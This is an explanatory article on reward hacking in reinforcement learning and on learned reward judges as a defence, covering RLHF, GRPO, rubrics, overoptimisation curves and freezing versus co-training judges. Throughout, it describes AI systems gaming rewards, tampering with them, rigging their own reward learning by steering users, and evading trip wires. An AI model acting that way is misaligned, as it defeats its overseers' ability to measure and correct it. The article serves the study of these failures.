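# Learned reward judges as a defence against reward hacking

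## What are a reward judge and reward hacking?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking occurs when the system raises its score in ways that do not serve its designers' purpose. A reward judge is a trained model that produces the score in place of a hand-written formula. Engineers first built such judges for tasks that nobody could reduce to a formula, such as giving a helpful answer. Judges have since attracted interest as a defence against reward hacking, because a judge that recognised a hack could refuse to reward it. But judges also make mistakes, and training encourages behaviour that exploits those mistakes as readily as it encourages good behaviour.

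### Policies, actions and rewards

Researchers use the word "policy" for the system being trained. Strictly, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, and learning means changing those probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as an example. The situation is the current room temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches at random and the temperature swings. Over many episodes, heating a cold room brings in more reward than heating a warm one, so the thermostat becomes more likely to turn the heater on when the room is cold and less likely to when it is warm.

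When the policy is a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is a complete answer, and the reward is usually one number for the whole answer. Training starts from a model that already writes fluently, rather than from random behaviour.

The reward is the only part of this loop that represents what the designer wants. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes what became a standard example of reward hacking, in which an agent was trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the points would reflect racing well. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to their reappearance. Although it caught fire,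 rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

In this example, the points are the proxy reward, which is the score used in training, and finishing the race is the true objective. Reward hacking is gaining proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true objective. An exploit is a particular kind of behaviour that the scoring overrates, such as the circling. The circling was easy to catch because anyone could watch the boat, but an exploit in a long medical answer or a large piece of code may be much harder to spot.

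*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed reward hacking among five research problems and suggested making the reward function itself an agent as one possible remedy.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes reward gaming from reward tampering. Reward gaming happens when the policy gets a high score for behaviour that doesn't deserve it, which a more accurate judge could in principle prevent. In reward tampering, the policy interferes with the judge, its inputs or its training data. A more accurate judge may not help with tampering, because the failure is in the security of the software and hardware around the judge.

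### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A better formula would have been easy to write for the boat race, but nobody has one for "a helpful and honest answer". Most people can still say which of two answers they prefer, and in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built a training method on that ability. They showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip was better. They asked for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because people found comparisons easier to give in some of the tasks. A neural network, the reward model, then learned to predict the choices, and its predictions served as the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest.

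Researchers then applied the method to language models, at first for narrow tasks such as summarising a text or continuing it in a given style. OpenAI extended it to a much broader range of written requests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking was split into pairs, so nine answers gave 36 comparisons. The reward model was a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

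A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model connects the numbers to the choices. If the reward model gives two answers the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, turns any difference into a probability: equal scores give one half, and a wide gap gives something close to 0 or 1. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training then minimises the loss

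$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}}),$$

averaged over all the pairs.

Suppose the reward model scores one answer 2.0 and another 1.0. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 0.73. If the labeller did prefer it, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31. If the labeller chose the other answer, the loss is $-\ln 0.27$, about 1.31, and training adjusts the gap more strongly. The strength of the adjustment is proportional to the probability the model gave the wrong outcome, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

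A reward model learns only the differences between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss as 2 and 1. Because the scores have no natural zero, OpenAI had to set one by shifting them until the example answers written by its labellers averaged 0. The data are also noisy. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Christiano and colleagues allowed for some of this noise in their formula by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better.

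The source of the comparisons matters most for reward hacking. The loss constrains the reward model's scores for answers similar to those that people compared. The model also scores answers unlike any of these, but no human judgments support those scores.

### The training objective

Reinforcement learning searches for high scores, including in places where the reward model has seen little. The usual objective therefore has two terms:

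$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the policy's answer to it. The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the policy's answers, and maximising it moves the policy towards answers the judge rates highly. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is under the policy than under the starting model. An answer that has become ten times likelier contributes $\ln 10$, about 2.3. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that subtracts 0.23 points of reward, so the change is worthwhile only if the judge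 scores the answer at least that much higher. The larger $\beta$ is, the closer the policy stays to the starting model and the less it can change to increase its reward.

One reason for the penalty is that it keeps the policy's answers close to the samples the reward model was trained on (*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, 2023). *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) warns that without such a restraint, the policy may exploit the reward model's imperfections and end up writing nonsense that scores well. Overoptimisation is the stage of training when the proxy reward is still rising but the true objective is falling.

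The penalty applies equally to useful changes and to exploits, because it measures distance from the starting model and not quality. A large enough error by the judge can also outweigh it. Under the exact solution to the objective, the policy's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model would produce an exploit once in a million answers, and every other answer earns the same reward. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the exploit makes up about 2% of the policy's answers if the judge overrates it by one point, and more than 99% if the judge overrates it by two. Real training stops well short of the exact solution, so these figures indicate only the direction of the effect.

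Raising $\beta$ therefore makes training safer but limits how much the policy learns. The alternative is to improve the judge. Engineers can keep updating it while the policy trains, which is called co-training. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017. Engineers can also train a separate attacker model to find exploits so that the judge can learn to reject them.

### LLM judges and rubrics

A reward model like InstructGPT's outputs a score without giving reasons. Many newer judges are large language models (LLMs) that write out an assessment before they give a verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes these judges as more accurate and interpretable than single-score reward models. According to the paper, engineers first built them by writing careful prompts, then by training on example judgements, and more recently by reinforcement learning on cases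 where a program can check the verdict. An LLM judge may therefore be trained by reinforcement learning, the same kind of training it later supervises.

A judge asked for one overall verdict has a lot of discretion. A rubric, which is a written list of weighted criteria, narrows what the judge has to decide. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the judge receives the question, the answer and one criterion, and replies only "True" or "False". Rubrics can be specific to each prompt. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which dealt with medicine and science, OpenAI's models o3-mini and GPT-4o used a reference answer to write a list of 7 to 20 items for each question, and labelled each item Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. Because no human expert had to write the lists, the method is affordable, but a gap in a list can go unnoticed.

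*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula that turns the ticks into a reward. It adds the weights of the desirable criteria that the judge finds satisfied and the undesirable ones that it finds absent, then divides by the total of all the weights, ignoring minus signs. The reward therefore lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a medical question has three criteria: the answer names the likely diagnosis (weight 5), it tells the patient when to seek urgent care (weight 3), and it recommends an unsafe drug (weight −2, a pitfall). An answer that gives the diagnosis, omits the warning and avoids the drug scores (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7. If the judge mistakes a vague closing phrase for the warning, the same answer gets 1.0. A judge's false-positive rate for a given kind of bad output is the share of those outputs that it accepts as good. This rate can be low on average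 but very high for one particular phrase.

Measuring such errors requires comparing the judge with something more accurate. Human experts are slow and expensive, so experiments often use a stronger "gold" grader as a stand-in for the true objective. For example, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and the larger GPT-OSS-20B as judges during training, then scored the finished policies with GPT-OSS-120B, which was not used in training. A stronger grader can still miss some of the same errors as the weaker one, so its scores are only indirect evidence of how well a policy meets the true objective.

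### From scores to updates: GRPO

Many of these experiments use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect, so that training can reinforce an answer for beating the expectation. GRPO does without that network. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt (64 of them in DeepSeekMath), the judge scores each one, and the average of the group serves as the expectation. The advantage of answer $i$ is

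$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

its distance from the group's mean in units of the group's spread, the standard deviation. Answers above the mean become likelier and answers below it less likely, in proportion to $A_i$. The KL penalty enters as a separate term.

Because scores are judged relative to the group, a judge that overrates every answer by half a point does no harm, but uneven errors can. Suppose the policy writes four answers to the medical question, all of which deserve 0.7. A correct judge scores them equally, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. If the judge instead scores one of them 1.0 because of the vague phrase, that answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. The reward part of the update then comes entirely from the judge's mistake. Dividing by the spread of the scores also makes the size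 of the error almost irrelevant, so overrating the answer by only 0.01 would give practically the same advantages. In a group of 64 with a single overrated answer, that answer's advantage is about 7.9. The algorithm limits how far any one update can move the policy, but an exploit that keeps appearing keeps being reinforced.

Odd behaviour in a policy trained this way can come from the optimiser as well as the judge. GRPO's formula can favour longer answers, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that a later variant, Dr. GRPO, aims to correct this bias. If a policy's answers grow longer during training, the cause may be a judge that scores long answers too highly, or it may be the optimiser.

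## What was proposed, and why should a judge that learns be harder to fool?

A reward function written as a formula stays the same however much the policy learns about it. The points in CoastRunners kept rewarding the circling boat because the scoring could not change in response. In June 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested making a reward function that could change in response to the policy. Their short paragraph on "Adversarial Reward Functions" reports no experiment, but it contains the main parts of the defence.

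### The reward function as a second agent

The proposal starts from the observation that a policy is in effect the adversary of its reward function, even without hostile intent. Training works as a search for mistakes in the scoring, and a more capable policy searches more thoroughly. A fixed reward function cannot respond to this search. Amodei and colleagues thought the reward function might be much harder to fool if it were an agent too and could explore the environment for itself. It could look for situations that the policy treats as highly rewarding but that a human would label as bad.

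The paper uses a cleaning robot as its running example. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can cover its camera instead of cleaning. Under the proposal, a reward agent would search through the behaviour that the robot rates highly, find a case where the robot stands in a dirty office with its camera covered, and show it to a person. The person would mark the case as bad, and the reward function would learn to stop rewarding it.

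Amodei and colleagues required the checking agent to be more powerful than the policy "in a somewhat subtle sense", and they did not define the phrase. A larger network could give the judge this advantage, but so could better information or more time for each answer.

The same paper also lists learned reward functions among the causes of reward hacking. A reward for an abstract goal such as "the office is clean" will probably depend on a neural network, and carefully chosen inputs can make neural networks badly wrong. An input can vary in thousands of directions, and a pathologically high score in just one of them may be enough for a policy to exploit. Replacing a formula with a learned judge therefore exchanges one set of errors for another. The case for doing so is that people can correct the judge's errors as the policy finds them.

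### What the argument needs

Amodei and colleagues did not spell the argument out, but it seems to need four premises:

1. The judge, or whoever trains it, can find the exploits.
2. The judge receives correct labels for them.
3. The judge generalises from those labels to similar exploits.
4. The policy then has nothing easier to exploit than to do the task.

Training the policy brings many exploits to the annotator's attention without a deliberate search. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games while an annotator compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, drawn at random from the agent's play. Their fullest schedule had 6,800 comparisons, or about 13,600 clips. If an exploit appeared in one clip in 100,000, the annotator would have about one chance in eight of seeing it. But if the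 exploit raises the reward, training makes it more common until it turns up in the clips, and the annotator can then mark it down.

However, the correction comes only after the policy has learned the exploit. That does no harm in an Atari game, but Leike and colleagues point out that there are emails a personal assistant should never write, even once. A judge that searched for exploits itself could find some of them earlier, and researchers have since trained models to do this. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), for example, an attacker model learns to write answers that one reward model scores highly and a second scores very low.

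A search for a judge's mistakes also needs some way to choose what to check. Christiano and colleagues asked people about the clips on which several reward models disagreed most, and found that in some tasks this gave worse results than choosing clips at random. Ibarz and colleagues saw no improvement from this method. A judge's uncertainty was a poor guide to its mistakes in these experiments, but both teams used small networks on games or simulated robots, so larger judges may do better.

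In most of the Atari runs, a program that read the true game score supplied the labels in place of a human annotator, so the labels were correct by construction. When Ibarz and colleagues used human contractors instead, the agents did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and better only in Beamrider. The contractors had tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The reward model learned this preference, which trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour that achieved nothing. In Montezuma's Revenge the contractors also penalised dying, which the game score does not, so part of the gap there came from a difference in objective rather than from labelling mistakes.

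Those contractors were judging less than two seconds of a video game. In their section on oversight, Amodei and colleagues imagine that the real measure of a robot's work is how happy the user would be after inspecting it for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so people will mislabel exploits that only a careful inspection would catch. Training on those labels teaches the judge to reward the exploits.

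Correct labels help little if each rules out only one answer. Leike and colleagues point out that a reward model has to be right about behaviour the policy has not yet tried, to steer the policy towards good behaviour and away from bad. But its scores are least reliable far from its training examples. One cause they describe is that many networks consist of units that extrapolate linearly, so the predicted reward can go towards plus or minus infinity as inputs become more extreme.

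A judge can also generalise too widely. Leike and colleagues want to keep solutions like Move 37, which no human would have recommended but which turned a game of Go in favour of the program AlphaGo. A judge that learned to penalise anything unusual would reject such moves along with many exploits.

The last premise does not require a perfect judge. Suppose the starting model writes a good answer once in a thousand attempts and an exploit once in a million, and the judge gives both the same high score. The exact solution to the training objective multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so good answers remain a thousand times as common. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the judge would have to score the exploit 0.69 points above the good answer to make the two equally common, because $e^{0.69/0.1}$ is about 1,000.

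On a harder task, the starting model might produce a good answer only once in a billion attempts. The exploit is then a thousand times as common as the good answer, so training will probably reinforce the exploit unless the judge scores it lower. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the premise is safest where the policy can nearly do the task already, and weakest on tasks far beyond its current ability, where people would most like reinforcement learning to help. The policy could also still tamper with the reward itself.

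### The comparison with generative adversarial networks

Amodei and colleagues compared their reward agent to a generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random noise into a sample, such as an image of a handwritten digit. The discriminator receives either a real sample or a generated one and outputs the probability that it is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. As each side improves, the other has to improve too.

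The two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a real sample, $z$ is random noise, $G(z)$ is the sample that the generator makes from it, and $D$ is the discriminator's probability that a sample is real. The first term is high when the discriminator gives real samples a high probability, and the second is high when it gives generated samples a low one. Training the discriminator raises the total. The generator affects only the second term, and it learns to lower that term by making samples that the discriminator rates as likely to be real.

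For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)},$$

where $p_g$ is the distribution of generated samples. If a particular image is three times as likely in the real data as in the generator's output, the discriminator gives it 0.75. The generator can then gain by producing that image more often, which brings the figure down. The process ends when the two distributions match and the discriminator outputs one half for everything.

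Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches this point if both networks have enough capacity and the discriminator reaches its best response at every step. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that this proof does not apply to real GANs, because engineers update the parameters of deep networks rather than the functions themselves.

Two practical lessons do carry over to judges. First, the generator and discriminator have to improve at a similar pace. If the generator trains too long against an outdated discriminator, it can collapse into producing only a few outputs, much as a policy can settle on one exploit of an outdated judge. Second, a discriminator can be too good too early. When it confidently rejects everything, the generator gets almost no information about how to improve, so Goodfellow and colleagues changed the generator's objective to avoid this. A judge that gives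 every answer in a GRPO group the same low score causes a similar problem, because all the advantages are then zero.

The comparison fails because the discriminator and the judge get their labels differently. Every update of the discriminator uses a fresh batch of real samples and an equal number of generated ones. The training program knows which samples the generator made, so the labels are never wrong and nobody has to supply them. A judge has no such supply of good behaviour, so a person has to look at what the policy did and decide whether it was good. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a person comparing behaviours provides only a few hundred bits per hour.

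Often nobody can supply examples of the desired behaviour. Christiano and colleagues designed their method for tasks where people can recognise what they want but can't demonstrate it. They used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated hopping robot to do backflips. A discriminator would have needed examples of that robot doing successful backflips before training could begin.

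When demonstrations exist, the comparison with GANs can be exact. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) proved that some versions are mathematically equivalent to a GAN. The policy is the generator, the learned reward is part of the discriminator, and the expert's demonstrations are the real samples.

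The demonstrations then also limit what the agent can learn from the reward. In some of their Atari runs, Ibarz and colleagues automatically labelled clips of an expert's play as better than clips of the agent's early attempts. This helped in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent is unlikely to find good play by chance, but it hurt in Breakout because the demonstrations lacked the strong strategy of tunnelling behind the wall.

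If even the best possible discriminator cannot tell a generator's samples from real data, the generator has done what its designers wanted, because the goal was to match the data. But if a judge scores all of a policy's answers highly, the policy may have learned the task or found an exploit that the judge cannot detect, and the scores alone cannot show which.

### Caps, combined rewards and trip wires

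Amodei and colleagues listed nine other approaches alongside the reward agent and called all of them preliminary. Several need fewer resources, and most can work with a learned judge.

One proposed defence is to cap the reward. A cap removes the incentive to gamble on a rare event with an enormous payoff, but Amodei and colleagues observed that it does not stop a robot from closing its eyes, because the robot collects only the ordinary reward for a clean room. Similarly, rubric scores cannot exceed 1, but the vague phrase in the medical example still raised an answer's score.

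Another proposal is to combine several reward functions, for instance by taking the average or the lowest score. Suppose three judges each accept a certain kind of bad answer 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three accept it only 0.1% of the time, so taking the lowest score gives strong protection. If they make the same mistakes, all three still accept it 10% of the time. Amodei and colleagues raised this problem themselves, noting that some bad behaviour may affect all the rewards in a correlated way. Judges trained on similar data seem likely to share mistakes.

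Designers can also plant a trip wire, a deliberate weakness that a well-behaved policy would leave alone, and stop training if the policy uses it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a simpler version that shuts the system down when its score is much higher than expected. A trip wire detects hacking without preventing it, and Amodei and colleagues warned that a capable enough agent might recognise the trap and keep hacking in less obvious ways. The simpler version also misses any exploit that earns a believable score.

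A trip wire could still give a learning judge examples of bad behaviour, and combining judges reduces the effect of each one's mistakes. None of the three methods repairs the reward function after the policy has learned to exploit it.

### Freezing the judge

The most direct alternative to a learning judge is to train the reward function in advance and then freeze it. Amodei and colleagues suggested this for cases where the agent can influence its own reward function. If the judge receives no new training data, the policy cannot affect what the judge learns. They added that the judge then cannot learn anything further, which may create other weaknesses.

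Freezing avoids more than sabotage. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analysed an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it, and showed that such an agent can have reason to push the learning towards a reward that is easier to earn, or to refuse to learn at all. For example, an assistant might get credit for giving its user what the user asks for, while still finding out whether the user wants a thorough report or a short one. If it can phrase the question so that the user picks the short one, it has made its job easier without breaking into any system.

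Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that would rule this out. A learning process is "unriggable" if the agent cannot steer it towards a reward that is easier to optimise. It is "uninfluenceable" if it learns facts about the environment that the agent's actions may reveal but do not decide. In the example, the user's preference would have to be a fact that the assistant discovers and cannot change by its choice of words.

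The risk depends on how training assigns credit. An ordinary GRPO update rewards an answer for its score from the current judge and gives no direct credit for influencing a later judge's scores. The incentive to influence later scores appears when an agent optimises over a period in which its own actions affect how the reward function changes.

The early experiments suggest that freezing the reward model seriously harms training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true objective, because the agent later reached situations that the early clips had not covered. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

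Ibarz and colleagues tested freezing under more favourable conditions. They took fully trained reward models from successful runs, froze them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. A finished reward model should have made the task easier, but the new agents did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents whose reward model had learned alongside them. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward climbed while the true game score collapsed.

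When feedback continued, the predicted reward still sometimes rose while performance fell, especially when the labels were noisy, but the agents recovered. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback had stopped. This is good evidence that a judge that keeps learning can close loopholes that a frozen one leaves open. The evidence is weaker for tasks where people provide the labels, because most of these runs took their labels from the true score.

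### Reward modelling as a research programme

Later in 2018, Leike and colleagues built a research programme around co-training, with the user giving feedback throughout. They split the problem of getting an agent to do what its user intends into two parts. The reward model learns what the user wants, and the policy learns how to achieve it. This split lets engineers test the reward model separately and find out whether a failure comes from the objective or from the policy.

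The programme rests on two stated assumptions. The first is that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough, given that most people manage to learn what others want. The second is that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues support the second with an analogy from computer science, where finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take an enormous amount of computation, but checking a proposed trip is quick.

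The analogy fits a learned judge only in part. The program that checks a round trip is always right, whereas a learned judge makes errors, and training pushes the policy towards them. Judging a typical answer may be much easier than writing it, but the judge has to judge even the most misleading answers the policy can find correctly.

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling for work that people cannot easily evaluate. In this method, agents trained on simpler tasks help the user judge a more capable agent. A person assessing a machine-written fantasy novel, for instance, might rely on other agents to summarise the plot and check character development. This would ease the shortage of good labels, provided the helpers' errors do not build up from one level to the next, which the paper left as an open question.

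Leike and colleagues held that reward gaming is solvable "in principle" by improving the reward model. They argued that if any acceptable behaviour exists, so does a reward function whose best policies always produce it. A trivial example gives reward only while everything the agent has done so far is acceptable. The argument is sound, but it does not show that a real network can represent such a function or learn it from a practical amount of data. Leike and colleagues described whether gaming can be overcome in practice as one of the biggest open questions, and possibly the greatest weakness of their approach.

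Leike and colleagues expected feedback during training to help, but saw that it responds only to what the policy has already done. So they also suggested training agents to search for weaknesses in the reward model, as security teams hire people to attack their own systems. The user would review each weakness and add it to the training data. This is close to the reward agent of 2016, but they were more explicit about the human work involved, warning that even if the method worked, it might need more labels than people could provide.

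## What happens when a learned judge stays fixed?

Ibarz and colleagues saw reward hacking with frozen reward models. It also occurs in language models, where researchers have measured how performance on the true objective changes as training pushes a policy towards high scores. The cause is largely statistical, and even a judge that is right about almost every answer can be hacked.

### Why selection favours the judge's errors

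An answer can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it, so a search for high scores finds both kinds of answer. The simplest search is best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws $n$ answers to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

Suppose the true quality of a policy's answers averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same mean and standard deviation. Across all answers, the judge is right on average. But if we draw 100 answers and keep the one with the highest score, that score will average about 3.5, of which only about 1.8 is true quality and the rest is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that when quality and error are both normally distributed, they contribute to a score in proportion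 to their variances. Halving the standard deviation of the error would reduce its share of the highest score from a half to a fifth.

Errors of this kind waste part of the search but never make the result worse, because expected quality still rises with the score. Rare, large errors can make it worse. Suppose the judge is exactly right about 999 answers in 1,000, and the remaining one is an exploit with a true quality of −1 and a score of 6. The search then selects the exploit whenever it appears.

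| Answers drawn | Chance of an exploit among them | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.58 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.84 | 2.17 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.99 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 6.00 | −1.00 |

This judge would probably look perfect on a test set of a few hundred answers. Searching through 100 answers also works well. With 10,000 answers, the search almost always returns the exploit, and the result is worse than a random answer.

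Real judges are also least reliable far from their training data, which is where strong optimisation takes the policy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that superficial features dominate the score there. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy's answers will then keep growing after the extra length stops helping.

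### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as their gold grader. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised policies from the GPT-3 family against each small model and recorded the gold score throughout. These models are small and old by current standards, but later experiments still follow the same design.

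They measured optimisation by the distance $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing among 1,000 answers gives about 5.9. The gain in gold score followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ take different values for each method and reward model. Roughly, $a$ describes how quickly optimisation improves the result, and $b$ describes how strongly the judge's errors reduce that improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite.

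Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak lies at $d = a/2b$ and the gain there is $a^2/4b$. For reinforcement learning the slope is $a - b\ln d - b$, which gives

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = b\, d_{\text{peak}}.$$

In an invented example for reinforcement learning with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gain peaks at about 1.8 when $d = e^{1.5}$, about 4.5, and falls back to zero when $d = e^{2.5}$, about 12.2. The second distance is about 2.7 times the first, and this ratio is the same for any $a$ and $b$. Without a KL penalty, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so training for about 2.7 times as long as it takes to reach the peak would cancel everything the policy had gained, while the judge's score kept rising.

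With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, or about 1,400 answers. Losing all of that gain would take about 200 billion answers. In practice, the compute needed for sampling limits the damage, but reinforcement learning has no such natural limit.

Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, while $a$ for reinforcement learning hardly changed. In the example, reducing $b$ from 0.4 to 0.32 would raise the peak gain from 1.8 to 2.7, so a modest improvement in the judge's robustness can increase the peak gain substantially.

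More training data also gave better gold scores, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't help, but using four times as many did.

A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between the judge's score and the gold score. The case for a learning judge depends on the assumption that a more capable policy searches more thoroughly for the judge's mistakes, and there was no sign of that in this experiment. However, it compared only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately and warned that the curves might not hold for policies that could.

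The gold model also made mistakes. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", one small reward model ranked "A sponge" highest among 10 answers, and the gold model scored it 0.48. Among 100 answers, the small model ranked a sentence about tornadoes highest, scoring it much higher than "A sponge", while the gold model scored it −0.34. Among 30,000, the small model's top answer was about potholes, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the correct answer.

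The formula also gives an estimate of how much gain is lost by keeping the judge fixed. If engineers split the same distance into $k$ rounds and train a new reward model for each, the predicted gain rises by $b\,d \ln k$. In the example, four rounds would add about 2.5 to the peak gain of 1.8. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that each new reward model is as good in its round as the original was in the first.

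Overoptimisation can occur without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

### How far a fixed set of comparisons can take a policy

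Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that training allows, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}.$$

While the allowed divergence $K$ is smaller than $\log M$, where $M$ is the amount of comparison data, letting the policy move further increases true reward. Once $K$ is larger, the comparisons contain too little information to guide the policy, and more optimisation risks making it worse. The allowed divergence should therefore grow very slowly, with the logarithm of the amount of data.

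To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and selected the best of up to 8,192 answers. The formula fitted the peak gains closely. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, that 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only about 40%. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the evidence supports slow growth more strongly than the exact formula. They also reweighted existing answers to imitate reinforcement learning but did not train any policies.

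Aouad and colleagues' proof assumes that whoever picks the pairs to compare does not know which answers are good. A judge that keeps learning gets labels on the answers that the policy currently favours, which are more informative than labels on pairs picked blindly. The limit therefore applies to a fixed dataset, and they leave the adaptive case to future work.

### Judges that reason before scoring

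The reward models in these experiments output a number directly. An LLM judge that first writes out its reasoning might be harder to exploit, but two experiments from 2026 gave conflicting results.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning judges on tasks where no program can check the answer. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges showed the familiar pattern, in which the training judge's scores rose but the gold judge's scores eventually fell. Policies trained with reasoning judges reached very high gold scores. Giving the non-reasoning judges rubrics written by the gold judge did not produce the same result, so clearer criteria did not substitute for reasoning. However, the gold judge was also a language model, so a very high score may mean that the policy had found answers that both judges overrate.

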